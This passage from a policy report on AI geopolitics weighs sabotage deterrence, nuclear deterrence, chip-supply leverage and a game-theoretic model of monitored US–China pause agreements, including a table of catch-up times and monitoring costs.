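A leader that protects its models from theft also makes cyberattacks harder and hides its progress, which could leave a rival unable to see the danger. Delaney therefore suggests that, for MAIM to work, developers should not aim for the highest level of security. This conflicts with the advice to protect a lead by preventing theft.

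#### Escalation and hidden computers

A threat to attack data centres could start the war it is meant to prevent, because the leader might retaliate or the attacker might strike the wrong target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry most about a leader whose projects can resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, perhaps because many AI systems find and fix flaws in their software. A rival could then attack those projects only with missiles.

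Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers. Without agreed warnings and gradual steps, frightened states might attack sooner and more violently. This is a good reason to prefer an orderly threat to an improvised one, but it does not show that states would keep to the agreed steps.

Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a leader, because stopping its programme would mean certainly losing it, while continuing would only risk that loss. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. Even if the threat failed to deter the leader, a successful attack would still check it, at the risk of a much wider conflict.

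The leader could also spread its training across many sites or move it underground. This would take time and money, which might let followers catch up. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary for building dangerous systems, so sabotage can only delay progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 36 data centres today would need only one two years from now. The newest systems would probably still need large sites, but destroying those sites would no longer keep everyone below today's frontier.

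Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks slow American AI development by at least six months. The estimate combines a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. These are one researcher's guesses, but deterrence can fail at several points even if the basic logic is sound.

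A close follower also has less reason to threaten sabotage, which becomes more attractive as catching up becomes less likely. Delaney notes that China might expect to copy or steal its way back to near-equality, and so see no need to risk a war.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A nuclear arsenal can deter a more advanced opponent because even a few surviving warheads can destroy cities. An attack that disabled 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a larger share. States can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable every launcher with tiny drones would probably miss some.

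Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects the leader to overcome such defences because better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could help locate missiles and submarines. A state that merely believed its weapons were vulnerable might put them on a more dangerous level of alert.

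Whether rivals can check the leader depends largely on whether it has turned its better software into weapons. A company or state could improve its software within months, but building thousands of interceptors would take factories and time. But finding submarines might take less new equipment, and an unexpected discovery could make an old defence useless.

The follower would struggle to adapt in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a new class of American submarine. The United States began building the first one in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI exposed a basic weakness in such a system, an 18-month takeoff would leave no time to replace it.

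Even a secure nuclear arsenal checks only some uses of a lead. A state can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent its own conquest, but not over a foreign company's high prices or another economy's faster growth. Similarly, the United States could not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to settle every dispute with the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons may therefore prevent a leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage while doing little to prevent a decisive economic one.

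### Control of the chip supply

A country can hold back a much more capable rival if it makes something the rival cannot quickly replace. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that print them. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block these supply chains for months or years.

A country may have little influence over the whole supply chain even if one of its companies is essential to it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) concludes that Europe's main strategic levers give it only limited influence. It puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5%. Europe also depends on the United States for security, energy supplies and digital services, so the US government could retaliate against a European embargo.

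An embargo stops only new deliveries, so it does less against a leader whose progress comes mainly from software, as in RAND's tests of late intervention. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that better algorithms and new domestic chip factories could weaken control over compute. A more capable leader might design substitutes sooner, though it would still have to build the factories.

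### Agreements to pause

Rivals could also agree to limit themselves. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, describes how the United States and China might do so. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only on audited computers and make their research transparent.

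Countries could make an agreement like this without having equally capable AI, but each would have to trust that it could discover a secret programme and respond before the other gained too much. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long that would remain possible.

#### The agreement game

The game gives each country a payoff in arbitrary units. If both pause, each gets 2.5, and if both race, each gets 1.0. A country that races while the other pauses gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

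Monitoring can make the pause worth keeping. If one country discovers the other's secret programme in time, it restarts its own, and both get 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheating country gets 3.2. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, cheating gives an average payoff of 2.5, the same as honouring the pause.

How quickly inspectors must discover a secret programme depends on how long the follower would need to catch up. During the pause, the capability gap stays the same but both sides keep adding chips, so the later the follower starts a secret programme, the faster it can close the gap. Using the equation for a follower's progress, Gan finds that catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. To keep the same chance of discovering the programme in time, inspectors have to search more intensively, which costs more.

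| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Gain from a pause before that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, but the cost of enough inspections to deter cheating would match the gain from pausing after only 18.9 months, when catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

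The same result shows why the capability gap is a poor measure of safety during a pause. At month 24, the gap is the same as it was at the start, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

#### What the 18.9 months depends on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The assumptions about lag, catch-up time and compute growth are the same as in Gan's model of the follower. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

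The date depends heavily on these inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold to month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, or if a country needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the countries also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research, it could last to month 25.5. The date is therefore unreliable, but in the model growing compute endangers any long pause because it shortens catch-up time. An agreement that also stopped compute from growing would prevent that.

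A follower with more compute would make the agreement harder to police. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost more than either country would gain. Near-equality may restrain whoever wins a race, but it also makes a secret attempt to win more dangerous.

The game also treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself, but in Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, the overtaken leader still finished first. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it in time, for example to disable the leader's computers.

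Sabotage could make an agreement last longer. In Gan's game, a cheat that is caught loses only its secret head start. If the other country could also wreck the secret programme, the cheat's payoff would be 0 instead of 1.0, and a 22% chance of timely discovery would be enough to deter it. By the same arithmetic, cooperation would hold to about month 30. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that wary states would not accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations. But the threat of sabotage would have to be credible, and a country that expected war to follow might not carry it out.

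### Which levers have to come before the gap

A chip embargo quickly becomes less effective once the leader's takeoff has begun. By Gan's formulas, freezing the leader's compute at the start of an 18-month takeoff would add about 14 months. Freezing it six months in would add about five months, and freezing it after a year would add just over one, because the leader would already have most of the chips it needed to finish. States would therefore have to impose an embargo while the leader's advantage still looked modest, when their own companies and allies would be least willing to accept the losses.

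Agreements also become harder as one side pulls ahead. Gan's example assumes that each country would end up with half the control in a race. If the leader could expect 55% of the control, cooperation would end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9, and at 60% it would end at month 2.9. The follower would get less from honouring the pause, so it would be more tempted to cheat. Inspectors would also need time to learn where the chips are before a pause began.

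Sabotage can still work across a wider gap, but its safer forms would probably stop working first. The leader's AI could learn to protect software long before it could protect a large building from missiles. A follower that delayed might lose the option of a limited cyberattack and have to choose between a military strike and doing nothing. To keep the milder options, it would need access to the leader's networks and good intelligence before the takeoff began.

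A second supplier can survive as long as customers have work that its models do well and the supplier can afford to keep running them. Even if the leader were years ahead, this competition would still restrain the price of that work, but it would give the supplier no influence over how the leader used its internal models.

Nuclear weapons probably last longest as a check on a leader, because the leader would have to be confident of stopping nearly all of them. States that rely on them still have to fix known weaknesses early, since replacing a submarine takes longer than most of the AI takeoffs researchers describe.
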